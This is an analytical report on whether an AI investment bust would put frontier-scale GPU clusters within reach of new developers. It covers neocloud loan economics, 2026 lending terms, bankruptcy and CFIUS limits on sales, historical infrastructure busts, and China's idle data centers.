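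## Forced sales of GPUs and data centers after an investment bust

If investors lose faith in AI, neoclouds that cannot repay their loans may have to sell their GPUs for far less than they paid. Such a distressed sale could, in principle, let a company buy a frontier-scale cluster that it could not have afforded to build. But the sale is more likely to change who owns the cluster than who uses it, because creditors usually earn most by keeping the GPUs rented to existing tenants. As of early December 2026, no large working AI cluster appears to have gone through a distressed sale.

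### How a GPU-backed loan fails

A neocloud usually borrows against its chips and its customers' contracts. For a large deal, it often sets up a separate company that buys the GPUs, collects the rent and owes the debt. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes one such company behind Colossus II, with about $7.5 billion from investors and $12.5 billion from lenders. The company leases its GPUs for five years to xAI, now SpaceX's AI arm. Its debt is secured by the GPUs, not by xAI's other assets.

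Suppose a neocloud buys 20,000 H100s for $1 billion, or $50,000 each including installation, which was Cheah's minimum estimate. It borrows 70 percent of the price at 10 percent interest and repays the loan in five equal yearly payments of $185 million. Customers rent the GPUs 90 percent of the time, which comes to 158 million GPU-hours a year. Power, space and staff cost an assumed 50 cents per rented hour. The rent at which the neocloud can just make its loan payments is

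break-even rent = yearly loan payment ÷ GPU-hours rented per year + running cost per GPU-hour

or about $1.67. The neocloud also wants to earn back the $300 million of its own money, and for that it needs more.

| Rent per GPU-hour | Result |
|---|---|
| Above $2.17 | The neocloud earns more than 10 percent a year on the whole $1 billion |
| $1.67 to $2.17 | The lender gets its payments, but the neocloud earns less than 10 percent or loses money |
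| $0.50 to $1.67 | The neocloud misses loan payments, but the GPUs still earn more than they cost to run |
| Below $0.50 | It is cheaper to switch the GPUs off |

The neocloud can therefore be insolvent across a wide range of rents that still make the cluster worth running. In October 2025, when one-year H100 contracts cost about $1.70, the neocloud would barely have made its payments. A larger loan leaves less room for rents to fall. At the same interest rate, a 90 percent loan would raise the break-even rent to $2.01, and a 50 percent loan would lower it to $1.34.

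Now suppose one large tenant pays $2.50 per GPU-hour and leaves after two years, when the neocloud still owes $459 million. New tenants will pay only $1.40. After running costs, the cluster brings in $142 million a year, $43 million less than the loan payment.

The lender could accept the smaller payments and wait. At $142 million a year, it would recover its money with interest in a little over four years instead of three. If it instead forced a sale at $300 million, it would lose $159 million. Waiting is better if rents stay at $1.40, but a lender that expects them to fall much further soon has a reason to sell early.

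A buyer who pays $300 million can recover that sum in three years, with 10 percent interest, by charging only about $1.27 per GPU-hour. The buyer can then undercut neoclouds that still owe their original loans, so one forced sale can push another neocloud into default.

A neocloud can also default while its tenants are still paying. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, argues that neoclouds will fail when they have to refinance, not for lack of demand. Feeley's example is also a $1 billion cluster with a 70 percent loan. If its resale value falls 57 percent in two years, as hourly H100 rents did between late 2023 and October 2025, the cluster is then worth about $430 million. Feeley leaves out repayments, but the size of the shortfall depends on them. With the yearly payments above, the neocloud would owe only slightly more than the cluster was worth. But if it had paid only interest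 and the whole $700 million came due, a new 70 percent loan would raise just $301 million. The neocloud would have to find the other $399 million itself, which it could not do if it had spent its income on more GPUs.

### Lending terms in 2026

Neoclouds' funding tightened in 2026 even though rents were high. CoreWeave, which owed $35.6 billion at the end of June, issued bonds that month at a yield of 9.675 percent. By mid-October the bonds yielded about 15 percent, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). That was about 10 percentage points more than US government bonds, the gap at which investors start to call a bond distressed. BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) reports that the bonds kept falling even after CoreWeave's chief executive pointed to its large backlog of orders.

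B300 rents were near their peak that week, so falling rents can't explain the slump. Feeley wrote later in October that there was no sustained recovery in H100 rents, but the price of one-year H100 contracts had risen almost 40 percent by March. Investors seem to have worried more about how much neoclouds were borrowing and about future rents.

CoreWeave could still get loans against particular customer contracts. Cape Fear Advisors found in company filings that the terms depend heavily on the customer's credit rating. The agreement for the June bonds caps such loans at 90 percent of the collateral's value for customers with investment-grade ratings, which mark them as unlikely to default, and at 75 percent for others. The lower cap applies to loans against OpenAI's contracts until OpenAI gets an investment-grade rating. It would also apply to Anthropic's, because Anthropic's only rating,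 from a smaller agency, is one step below investment grade. The table shows loans from 2026, with interest given as the margin over a standard benchmark rate.

| Loan | Main customers | Share lent | Interest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, March | Reportedly Meta | 90% | 2.25 points |
| Nscale, Texas site | Microsoft | Up to 90% | 2.375 points |
| CoreWeave, May | Not investment grade | 71% | 4.50 points |
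| CoreWeave, August | Reportedly Anthropic and the trading firm Jane Street | 70% | 5.50 points |

Lenders have reportedly cut the share they usually finance from 80 percent to 50 percent, but this claim has no clear original source, and CoreWeave's loan terms do not support it. The share CoreWeave could borrow against lower-rated customers barely changed between May and August, while the interest margin on its loans rose by a full percentage point. Smaller neoclouds may have had to accept worse terms in private deals.

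Musk said in October that lenders had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that depend on AI data centers. He has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX competes with neoclouds and had just borrowed $40 billion for GPUs. Lenders were still funding contracts with strong customers. The neocloud Lambda raised about $1 billion in August for chips that Microsoft will lease (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal*). In late November, CoreWeave's banks were preparing to sell a $4.5 billion loan backed by a contract with Meta (东方财富网, 2026, *CoreWeave的合作银行将于下周出售一笔规模45亿美元、依托Meta合同的贷款*).

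Other neoclouds struggled to raise long-term money, as Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) reports:

- Nebius took a $3.5 billion loan that lasts only 364 days, with an interest margin that rises every 90 days.
- Firmus, which rents GPUs to companies such as Meta and OpenAI, called off its stock market listing in October, with up to $550 million in advance payments for chips due by December.
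- TensorWave signed a $6.5 billion lease on a data center in Texas that had no money for construction.

If Firmus or TensorWave ran out of money, much of what they planned would never get built. Tighter lending of this kind reduces future compute supply without putting a cheap cluster on the market.

### What a buyer would get

A neocloud and its creditors can sell many different things, and a new developer could train a model on only a few of them.

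| Item for sale | What the buyer gets | Use for training |
|---|---|---|
| The loan | The right to the payments | None, unless the borrower defaults and the buyer takes over the cluster |
| The neocloud's customer contracts | The rent, and the duty to serve the tenants | None, because the tenants keep the GPUs |
| A tenant's lease | The GPUs for the rest of the term | Immediate, if they form a large enough cluster |
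| The chips | Hardware without power or a network | Only after months of work |
| The building and its power connection | Somewhere to run GPUs | Only with GPUs from elsewhere |
| The whole company | Everything, including debts and tenants | Only as the tenants' contracts end |

The largest sales of 2026 were of loans. *Bankernas AI-larm* (Colliander, 2026) reports that in August, banks led by Morgan Stanley planned to sell $15 billion of debt on a data center in Hubbard, Texas, that was still under construction and already leased to Anthropic. In November, an unnamed seller offered about a dozen data-center loans worth $500 million, according to *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026). Such sales can show that lenders are nervous, but they don't give new users access to GPUs.

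Used chips are also for sale. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* describes an October listing of 9,600 A100s, the model before the H100, in 300 racks for $59.7 million. At 40 percent utilization, they could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in about 97 days. But the seller had already taken the machines out of service, so a buyer would need a building, cooling, nearly 4 megawatts for the GPUs alone, and engineers to reassemble the cluster. Renting H100s for the same run would cost about $21 million, roughly a third of the asking price.

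Renting would also be cheaper in the example of the 20,000 H100s. They could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in just under five months, which would cost $98 million at the reduced rent of $1.40 per GPU-hour, a third of what the buyer pays for the cluster. A developer planning a single run therefore gains more from lower rents after a crash than from the chance to buy. Buying makes sense for a developer that can keep the GPUs busy for years.

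A cluster also loses value if the people who run it leave. GPUs in a large cluster fail every day, and McNulty points out that some produce wrong answers without crashing, which can ruin a model without anyone noticing until the run is over. The operations team knows which racks overheat and which repairs failed, and much of this is not written down. A new developer that bought a neglected cluster would have to learn these things itself while paying for idle GPUs.

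Lenders would struggle to price GPUs in a forced sale. Airlines' creditors can use certified appraisers and decades of aircraft sales records, as McNulty points out, but GPUs have only a few new price indexes. In 2025, xAI had to offer lenders up to 12.5 percent interest to borrow $5 billion. McNulty believes this was partly because the lenders were guessing what the GPUs would be worth.

### Legal limits on a sale

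After a default, a lender can usually seize the assets that secure its loan. In 2022 the lender Generate took over two sites it had financed for Compute North, which hosted bitcoin miners' machines. Compute North then filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, according to CoinGeek's *Compute North files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy with 500m in debt*. Chapter 11 lets an American company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells its assets, and generally stops creditors from seizing more without the court's permission. But if a separate company owns a neocloud's GPUs, that company may stay out of the neocloud's bankruptcy, and its lenders can then seize the GPUs sooner.

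In a typical bankruptcy sale, one bidder sets a minimum price, others can offer more, and a judge must approve the sale. The former bitcoin miner Poolin filed for bankruptcy in July 2026 with a $52 million minimum bid for its Texas operations (The Block, *Former bitcoin miner Poolin files Chapter 11, sets $52 million floor bid*, 2026). Its machines there had stopped 12 days earlier.

These rules favor the lender over an outside bidder. A secured lender can normally bid the debt it is owed instead of cash, so the lender in the example could offer up to $459 million this way. An outsider would win only by paying more than the lender thought the cluster was worth.

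With the court's approval, a bankrupt neocloud can transfer customer contracts to the buyer of its assets or cancel them. A customer paying much less than the market rate might have its contract canceled and lose its GPUs. After a crash, however, most customers would be paying more than the market rate, so the buyer would want to keep them.

A bankrupt company may not own all of its hardware. NFN8, another bitcoin miner, had obligations to more than 250 equipment lessors when it filed for bankruptcy in February 2026, according to Chapter11Cases' *Bitcoin Mining Company NFN8 Group Files Chapter 11 After Fire Cuts Capacity*. If a neocloud had leased its GPUs from that many owners, a buyer might have to negotiate with all of them to keep a cluster together.

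Foreign buyers face a further review. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, examines deals, including bankruptcy sales, that would give a foreigner control of an American business. The president can block these deals on national-security grounds. CFIUS would probably have authority over the purchase of a working data center with its staff and customers, but might not over the purchase of chips alone. A foreign lender does not normally need CFIUS approval to make a loan, but may need it to take control of the business after a default.

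US export rules depend on a chip's performance and destination, so a used H100 needs a license for China just as a new one does. A seller in a hurry will therefore tend to prefer an American buyer who leaves the GPUs where they are.

### The likely buyers

Feeley expects hyperscalers, other companies with strong credit, and sovereign (state-owned) investment funds to buy most of the failed neoclouds' sites. They would mainly want the electricity. The median US power project completed in 2025 took 61 months from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, while Nvidia ships more GPUs every quarter. A hyperscaler might buy a site and replace its old GPUs with new ones. The old GPUs would then be for sale separately from the site.

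Leading AI labs could also bid, but a lab that mainly wants compute for the next year or two has less reason to buy, since it can wait to lease from the new owner.

Private funds made many of the loans, so they may end up owning GPUs and data centers without meaning to. xAI's $5 billion borrowing gave its lenders the right to take over the original Colossus cluster and rent it to other AI companies until the lenders had recovered their money. Funds such as Apollo, one of the lenders McNulty names, do not normally run GPU clusters, so they would have to keep the existing staff or hire another cloud company.

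Sovereign wealth funds could buy these assets because their money does not come from the AI boom and they can wait years for a return. Some might want the compute for their own country's developers, which would change who uses it, but the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) could object to a sale or set conditions on it.

Chip brokers would take whatever hardware is left. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) covers one marketplace that opened in July. A broker can sell a few servers at a time to universities or small companies, but this breaks up the cluster.

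### Whether the tenants would change

The effect of a default on who trains models depends mostly on whether the landlord or the tenant has failed.

If a neocloud fails while its tenants are healthy, the tenants will probably stay. The lenders approved the loan because of those tenants, whose rent is the surest way to recover the money. Experts quoted in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) expect a restructuring or a change of owner, with little disruption for customers beyond new prices. One of them, Holger Mueller of Constellation Research, said customers who only train models could simply move to another cloud. A glut would make that easier, so a troubled training cluster might lose its customers faster than one that serves users.

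Nvidia also has reason to prevent forced sales, since cheap used GPUs would compete with its new ones. It has promised more than $170 billion in support for neoclouds, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*. It could cut its prices so neoclouds need to borrow less. But Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Nvidia would lose a third of its gross profit on each sale if it covered the quarter of the price that lenders will not fund for lower-rated customers. Nvidia could do that more easily for a few neoclouds than for the whole industry.

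If a leading lab fails or cuts back, its clusters will need new tenants, and this is the more plausible way for someone new to get frontier-scale compute. The closest case so far is the 50,000 H200s that Anthropic may give up, which SpaceX has offered for rent rather than for sale. Parekh relays SemiAnalysis's view that SpaceX is in a hurry because most of its leases are short and many of Nvidia's next chips will arrive in 2027. Neither company was in distress, but a lender that took over a similar cluster would face much the same choice.

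Even then, the loan terms would favor an established company as the next tenant. A cluster leased to an investment-grade customer can support a loan of up to 90 percent of its value, compared with 75 percent if the customer is an unrated startup. On the $430 million cluster in Feeley's example, the difference is about $65 million. An owner short of cash might therefore accept a lower rent from Microsoft than from a newcomer.

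The newcomer would also need the example cluster for only five months to finish its 10^26 FLOP run, while the lender needs more than four years of rent. The newcomer would have the best chance of getting the GPUs if it paid in advance and if the chips were old enough that no large company wanted a long lease on them.

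## Who used the capacity left by earlier infrastructure busts

After several earlier investment booms, infrastructure that had cost billions of dollars sold for a few percent of that. Established companies took over many of the largest networks. Some newcomers also built on these bargains, and people who hope for cheap compute after an AI bust often expect newcomers to do the same. Newcomers in the earlier busts often gained more from paying low prices to use infrastructure than from owning it.

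### British railways in the 1840s

Many people, including the economist Paul Krugman, have compared the AI boom to Britain's railway mania. In 1845 and 1846, Parliament authorized more than 7,000 miles of new line, though companies never built some of it. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) reports that spending peaked in 1847 at £44 million, almost as much as the national government's budget. Relative to the size of the economy, the whole mania cost the equivalent of $4 trillion in the United States in 2010.

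Railway shares began to fall in the autumn of 1845, but companies kept building for years because a half-built line would earn a small return only if they finished it. Even in 1850, the railways invested more than in any year before 1845.

After Britain's railway mania, shareholders bore the losses while the companies kept running, so there was no great sale of bankrupt lines. Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain*, calculate that share prices had fallen 66 percent from their peak by April 1850. Dividends fell from 7.0 percent of the shares' face value in 1847 to 2.7 percent at the end of 1850. Shares in the York and North Midland Railway, which had once reached £120, were down to £20 by late 1849. The company's older lines still earned about 10 percent in 1850, but the lines it had added during the mania made a small loss.

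Between 1843 and 1850, the established railways' average network grew from 36 miles to 153, through mergers and new construction. They built some lines that they expected to lose money, because they feared losing more if a rival built them. They also leased smaller companies' lines by guaranteeing the owners a fixed dividend. One merged company, the London and North Western, had more capital than the Bank of England by the end of 1850.

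Railways founded from 1844 onward earned less per mile in 1850 than established companies did, and their return on capital was lower. Campbell and Turner also found that companies with larger networks were more profitable, although they had full-year profit figures for only 17 companies.

Customers probably gained the most from the overbuilding. Railway passenger numbers rose 180 percent during the 1840s while passenger revenue rose only 109 percent, so the average passenger paid about a quarter less. Shorter journeys may explain part of the drop, but average fares fell in every class. Passengers could ride each line as soon as it opened, without waiting for anyone to invent a new use for it.

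### Fiber and undersea cables after 2000

Between 1998 and 2000, telecom companies spent more than $100 billion on fiber-optic cables across the United States, expecting internet traffic to grow explosively, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). Traffic grew, but not fast enough to pay for all the cables, and many of their owners went bankrupt. By August 2004, American owners had sold international telecom infrastructure worth some $30 billion for about $4 billion, according to an estimate by an OECD spokesman cited in CRN's *India's Tata Group Acquires Tyco Network At Bargain Price*.

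Cogent Communications, a young internet provider run by its founder, is the best example of a newcomer that bought assets cheaply. In April 2002 it paid $10 million for most of the US operations of PSINet, a pioneering internet provider. The purchase included customers, a backbone network and equipment, according to Light Reading's *Washington court OKs Cogent Communications' acquisition of PSINet's US assets*. PSINet owed almost $4 billion to bondholders and other unsecured creditors, as InternetNews' *Court Approves Final PSINet Breakup* reports. This debt doesn't measure what the assets cost to build, because PSINet had also spent money on things Cogent did not buy.

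Cogent later bought parts of other failed companies. Converge Digest's *Cogent Acquires Fiber Network Solutions* lists a network in New York City and agreements that let Cogent run cables into office buildings. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, says Cogent bought 13 carriers in total for $60 million, including property and equipment worth $4 billion. The PSINet price is more reliable because it comes from a court-approved sale.

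Even Cogent did not own the fiber, the longest-lasting part of its network. It was still leasing its American long-distance network in 2022, when it agreed to take over Sprint's old fiber business from T-Mobile for $1 (IEEE ComSoc's *T-Mobile sells Sprint wireline business to Cogent for $1*). Under the deal, Cogent also took on the cost of running the Sprint network, and T-Mobile agreed to buy services from Cogent. By then Cogent, which had started as a newcomer, had competed for two decades by using its own equipment and rented fiber to serve its own customers.

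Google was looking for unused fiber by 2005. It was new to the telecom business, but its advertising already made large profits, so it could have afforded a network without a crash.

The undersea cables went to bigger companies. Tyco, an industrial conglomerate, had built a 60,000-kilometer network, and an analyst quoted by Light Reading estimated that the company had spent about $3 billion on it. In November 2004 Tyco agreed to sell the network to the Indian company VSNL for $130 million (*Tyco To Sell Its Tyco Global Network To India's VSNL*, 2004), about 4 percent of the estimated cost. The purchase made VSNL one of the world's largest suppliers of undersea capacity, according to the NZ Herald.

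VSNL was new to most of these routes, but it was India's former state telecoms monopoly and now belonged to Tata, one of the country's largest business groups. In 2004, srs, a contributor to a network engineers' mailing list, wrote that VSNL had long controlled the Indian end of another undersea cable, FLAG, and had sold little of its capacity, at high prices. Then VSNL's main rival, Reliance, bought FLAG. Like the British railways, VSNL may have bought a network partly to defend its position at home.

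A low purchase price also did not guarantee a profit. Light Reading's analyst pointed out that all undersea networks are expensive to maintain and wondered whether any of the owners could make money.

### Global Crossing's two foreign bidders

Global Crossing spent $7 billion on a worldwide fiber network and then went bankrupt. In August 2002 it accepted a joint bid from Hutchison, a Hong Kong conglomerate, and ST Telemedia, a company owned by Singapore's government. Lightwave's *Global Crossing accepts USD500m bid from Hutchison and ST Telemedia* (2002) put the bid at $500 million, but a later agreement filed with the FCC, the US telecom regulator, lists a $250 million investment for 61.5 percent of the company. That price valued the whole company at about $407 million, or 6 percent of what it had spent on the network.

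The two bidders for Global Crossing each offered $125 million, but only one got through the US government's security review of foreign investors. American politicians objected to Hutchison because it was based in Hong Kong (Tech Monitor). The Defense Department also resisted the sale, and Global Crossing hired Richard Perle, who chaired an advisory board to the department, to help overcome that resistance (Converge Digest).

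Hutchison withdrew on April 30, 2003. Hutchison Telecommunications (2003) said it had failed to agree on a suitable structure with the US authorities in a reasonable time, and that a minority stake was not central to its strategy. ST Telemedia took over Hutchison's half of the investment the same day, according to Light Reading's *STT Grabs Hutch's GlobalX Stake* (2003).

The regulator approved the sale that October, 14 months after the original agreement. According to the FCC's *Global Crossing Transaction Approved* (2003), approval depended on the companies following a network security agreement they had negotiated with the FBI and the departments of Justice, Defense and Homeland Security. The regulator was therefore willing to accept ownership by a foreign state, in this case Singapore, under conditions.

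The sale changed who owned the network much more than who used it. The regulator approved it partly because customers would keep their service. ST Telemedia was new to the American domestic market, though SingTel, an affiliate in the same group, dominated telecoms in Singapore.

### Iridium's satellites

Iridium sold telephone service through 66 satellites that Motorola and other investors had spent more than $5 billion to develop. Few consumers wanted its expensive phones, and the company went bankrupt in August 1999. The system had cost another $1 billion to operate in its first year, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Iridium*, so running it could have ruined even a new owner who got the satellites for free.

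Several investors looked at Iridium. The telecom entrepreneur Craig McCaw had an option to buy the assets but declined, and by June 2000 Motorola was planning to start bringing the satellites down on July 1 (Satellite Today, 2000). Investors led by Dan Colussy, a former president of the airline Pan Am, eventually bought the system for $25 million, half a percent of its cost. FlightGlobal gives the price as $6.5 million, but Aviation Week's *Colussy-led group cleared to buy Iridium assets* suggests that was only the cash part.

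The US government did more to save Iridium than the low price of its satellites did. In December 2000 the Defense Department signed a two-year, $72 million contract, almost three times what the buyers paid for the satellites, according to Good Morning America's *Pentagon Moves to Keep Iridium Satellites Aloft* (2000). The contract covered up to 20,000 government users. FlightGlobal reported that with that income, Iridium needed only 40,000 more subscribers to break even.

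The new owners then focused on industrial customers rather than consumers. SatNews' *An Iridium Story of Never Say Die* (2009) found the company in good health almost a decade later. Of all these buyers, Colussy's group fits the popular story best, because outsiders bought the whole system and found a different market for it. But they had a large customer ready before completing the purchase.

### From cryptocurrency mining to AI

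CoreWeave, now one of the largest neoclouds, began in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner called Atlantic Crypto. Miners earn digital coins by performing huge numbers of calculations, and they used GPUs to mine some currencies, such as Ethereum. When cryptocurrency prices collapsed about two years later, the founders renamed the company and raised money to buy as many GPUs as they could from struggling miners, according to *How CoreWeave Went From Crypto Mining to Wall Street's A.I. Bellwether* (2025).

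CoreWeave rented out its GPUs for visual effects and other work before demand for AI surged, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia-backed AI cloud provider increases use of cryptocurrency mining facilities*. Its revenue was only $16 million in 2022. After ChatGPT came out that November, CoreWeave's *Prospectus* shows revenue rising to $229 million in 2023 and $1.9 billion in 2024.

Secondhand GPUs from cryptocurrency miners can't have supplied much of CoreWeave's growth. By the end of 2024 the company was running more than 250,000 GPUs, and lenders had committed $12.9 billion to its expansion. The secondhand chips probably helped mainly by giving CoreWeave experience and its first customers while it was small, so it was ready to borrow money and buy new chips when demand arrived.

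Bitcoin miners' sites have been more useful for AI than their machines. Most miners use chips that can do only one kind of calculation and can't train AI models, but their sites have large power connections. In June 2024 CoreWeave signed a 12-year deal for 200 megawatts at sites owned by the bitcoin miner Core Scientific (The Block, *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum*). In July 2025 it offered about $9 billion for the whole company (Weiss, 2025, *CoreWeave's $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific provides an AI road map*). The 2024 deal benefited both CoreWeave, the newcomer, and the established owner of the sites, which found a tenant without having to sell.

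### How GPUs differ from fiber

The table compares the prices with the original costs and shows how long the assets sat idle before reuse. The idle time is listed as zero for a system that kept its old customers.

| Asset | Price as a share of cost | New owner | Wait for a new use |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | No general sale | Mostly existing companies | None |
| PSINet's US network | – | Cogent, a newcomer | None |
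| Global Crossing | 6% | A Singaporean state company | None |
| Tyco's undersea cables | 4% | India's former state monopoly | None |
| Iridium | 0.5% | A group of outside investors | More than a year |
| Miners' GPUs | – | CoreWeave, a newcomer | Three to four years for AI |

Buyers of fiber lost little by waiting, because a cable can stay useful for decades. As electronics improve, its owner can also make it carry more data by replacing the equipment at each end. Old GPUs become less competitive as electronics improve, because at the usual pace a new chip offers three to four times as much computing performance per dollar as one bought four years earlier. Even in the 14 months that Global Crossing spent waiting for approval, GPU performance per dollar would rise 40 to 50 percent at that pace.

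Mining machines became uneconomic even faster. *Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) cites an estimate that a bitcoin mining machine had an economic life of only 16 months, although miners spread its cost over five years in their accounts. At that rate, CoreWeave's 12-year deal with Core Scientific would span the lifetimes of nine successive mining machines.

GPUs have held up better than that. The aging H100 was still the cheapest chip to rent per operation in late November 2026, but scarcity was keeping rents for newer chips high. If the next surplus consists of new chips, anyone who bought old chips will have to compete with that surplus.

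The buyer in the earlier example, who gets 20,000 H100s for 30 percent of their original cost, has to charge about $1.27 per GPU-hour. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast, so its owner could charge $2.90 for the same cost per operation. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that new Blackwell capacity costs about $2 to $2.70 per GPU-hour to build, before electricity and staff. New chips could therefore roughly match the price of training on H100s bought at a 70 percent discount. A buyer who paid only 4 percent of the original cost, as VSNL did for Tyco's cables, could charge much less, but would still have to pay for power and repairs.

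A developer that wants to train only one model has little reason to own old GPUs. It can benefit from overbuilding by renting compute at a lower price, much as Victorian railway passengers benefited from lower fares. It would still need money, which could be scarce after a crash. Krugman notes that falling railway investment pushed Britain into a nasty recession.

Buildings and power connections are more like fiber, because a new owner can keep using them through several generations of chips. A newcomer that bought an empty site would still have to buy GPUs to fill it, which CoreWeave did by borrowing billions of dollars. Lenders supported CoreWeave during a boom but might refuse a similar company after a bust, while hyperscalers could buy the chips with their own money.

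An AI bust might also leave fewer finished projects than the railway mania did. A railway company had to spend most of the money before it could run a train, so finishing a nearly complete line made sense. In a data center, the chips usually make up most of the cost and arrive last. A developer that has not yet committed to buying them can stop after putting up the building and connecting the power, which would leave a site for a future owner but no compute to rent.

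## Idle data centers in China and states that want more compute

China built too many AI data centers in 2023 and 2024, and many of them stood idle. Few of the idle sites had enough good chips in one place to train a large model, so China's leading AI labs were still short of compute and rented it abroad. Since November 2026 the US has also restricted those rentals, so surplus compute in other countries may not help Chinese labs much, even if it is cheap. Governments on better terms with the US could use that surplus more easily, though the models they have trained so far are well below the frontier.

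### How much capacity stood idle

Chinese companies and local governments announced more than 500 data center projects in 2023 and 2024 and finished at least 150 of them, MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025. A Reuters review of procurement documents, carried by Malay Mail (2025), found that state investment in computing centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion yuan (about $3.4 billion) in 2024.

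Many data center builders had no customers lined up. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments expected state bodies and state-owned firms to buy the capacity. *Tech war* (Che, 2024) quotes an employee of a Chinese chip startup who said that provincial governments wanted to help the local economy and gave little thought to how the centers would operate. A national program called Eastern Data, Western Computing also steered projects to western China, where energy is cheap but few AI companies are based.

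The best-known estimate of the glut, that up to 80 percent of the new capacity was unused, is poorly supported. MIT Technology Review took this upper limit from Chinese news outlets and did not explain how they had counted. It is also unclear how many of the unused chips were surplus compute, meaning they worked and had no tenant, and how many were rented but rarely used or had never been switched on.

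Other estimates also suggest that much of the capacity is idle, but they don't confirm the 80 percent figure. Four people told Reuters that utilization was around 20 to 30 percent, but this doesn't show how many chips were unrented, since a chip can be rented all month and run for only a quarter of it. Che cites a rate below 5 percent, but that is for ordinary processors in privately held servers, not GPUs. According to an undated Sixth Tone opinion piece, *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*, the state planning agency set a goal of getting at least 60 percent of data centers online by the end of the year, so officials presumably thought that fewer were running.

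Rents are easier to check. MIT Technology Review reported a monthly rent of 75,000 yuan for a server with eight H100s, down from a peak of about 180,000. The 2026 figures in the table are for the area around Beijing and come from CFi.CN's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026), which reports stockbrokers' research. The table converts monthly rents to dollars per hour using 730 hours a month and an exchange rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar for the first two rows and 6.7 for the others.

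| Period | Eight-GPU H100 server, per month | Per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 180,000 yuan | $4.28 |
| Early 2025 | 75,000 yuan | $1.78 |
| June 2026 | 65,000 yuan | $1.66 |
| November 2026 | 96,000 yuan | $2.45 |

The price of renting an H100 in China fell 58 percent from its peak to early 2025. H100 rents elsewhere fell about as much between late 2023 and October 2025, so the Chinese drop looks like part of a worldwide slump. It is weak evidence about the idle data centers, many of which had other chips.

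The glut appears to have begun before DeepSeek released R1, the model Sixth Tone blames for it. An official at a state research center warned in April 2024 that building too much too early could create a glut, and Che was describing idle sites by that October. R1, which matched a leading American model with far less compute, came out in January 2025. DeepSeek more likely prolonged the glut by persuading other companies to stop training their own models. Of 144 companies that had registered language models with the Chinese internet regulator in 2024, only about 10 percent were still investing in large-scale training by the time of Sixth Tone's article. As in the US in 2024, compute got cheaper while the number of companies training models fell.

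### Why the labs could not use it

MIT Technology Review described centers that inexperienced companies had built hastily and that fell short of industry standards. Such a center may still be good enough to rent out a few servers, but its faults would matter much more in a long training run.

Remote sites were a problem mainly for inference. The western data centers were supposed to respond to users in the east within 20 milliseconds by 2025, and many missed that target, the project manager told Reuters. A training run has no users waiting, so a developer could in principle train a model as well in Xinjiang as in Shanghai. But by early 2025 most Chinese AI companies wanted to adapt and run existing models, and they preferred smaller data centers near the big cities for that work.

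For the few labs still training large models, the chips were probably a bigger obstacle than the distance. US export controls kept the best Nvidia chips out of China, and government-backed projects were tacitly ordered to prefer domestic chips. Che's sources said that chips from different Chinese makers are hard to configure together, especially in clusters of more than 10,000. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime said that domestic GPUs worked only with certain models. Many centers also mixed Nvidia chips with Huawei's Ascend chips, which need different software.

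Helen Fang, a research head at the bank HSBC, told the South China Morning Post that some government-backed centers sat idle because they were far from the largest cities or too small for what most customers wanted. At the early 2025 rent, a 10^25 FLOP run on H100s would have cost only about 90 million yuan ($12.5 million). But it needs around 400 eight-GPU servers in one connected cluster, so a hundred idle centers with 50 servers each would not have helped much.

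Some sites were large. China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company, opened a data center in Harbin with 18,000 Chinese-made GPUs. Even if each had only a quarter of an H100's throughput, the 18,000 would match 4,500 H100s and could complete 10^25 FLOP in about 65 days at 40 percent utilization. A lab probably couldn't have reached that utilization with the Chinese software available in 2024.

The biggest Chinese companies may have used more state-backed computing capacity than reports of idle data centers suggest. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the top US hyperscalers outspent the four largest Chinese firms on AI infrastructure by roughly eight to one. It says one possible reason is that the Chinese firms rely on state-backed data centers as much as on their own. If so, leading developers did use some of the capacity built during the boom, and the rest sat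 idle because they did not want it.

### What the state did with the surplus

The government tried to find users for the idle centers and to stop local officials from building more. A new center in Zhengzhou reportedly gave local technology firms vouchers for free computing time. Vouchers suit companies that want to run or fine-tune a model on a few servers, but they don't make a small center larger.

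China's more ambitious plan was to join the centers into a national network. Gong (2025) reports in *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* that the industry ministry aimed to set common standards for linking different systems by 2026 and to fully connect public computing power by 2028. The ministry was also working with the three state telecom companies on a cloud service to sell surplus compute. Customers would state how much compute they needed without having to know which chips supplied it.

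A network linking the idle centers could work well for jobs that fit inside one center, because the software only has to find a free machine of the right kind. It could not combine the centers into a single training cluster. Industry sources and policy advisers told Reuters that even matching jobs to machines would be difficult, partly because the centers use a mix of chips.

China's planning agency reviewed the whole sector and tightened its scrutiny of projects planned after March 20, 2025. It banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. It also planned to require new projects to have a purchase agreement and a minimum utilization rate, according to a person familiar with the review. Investors were already pulling back, with more than 100 project cancellations in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

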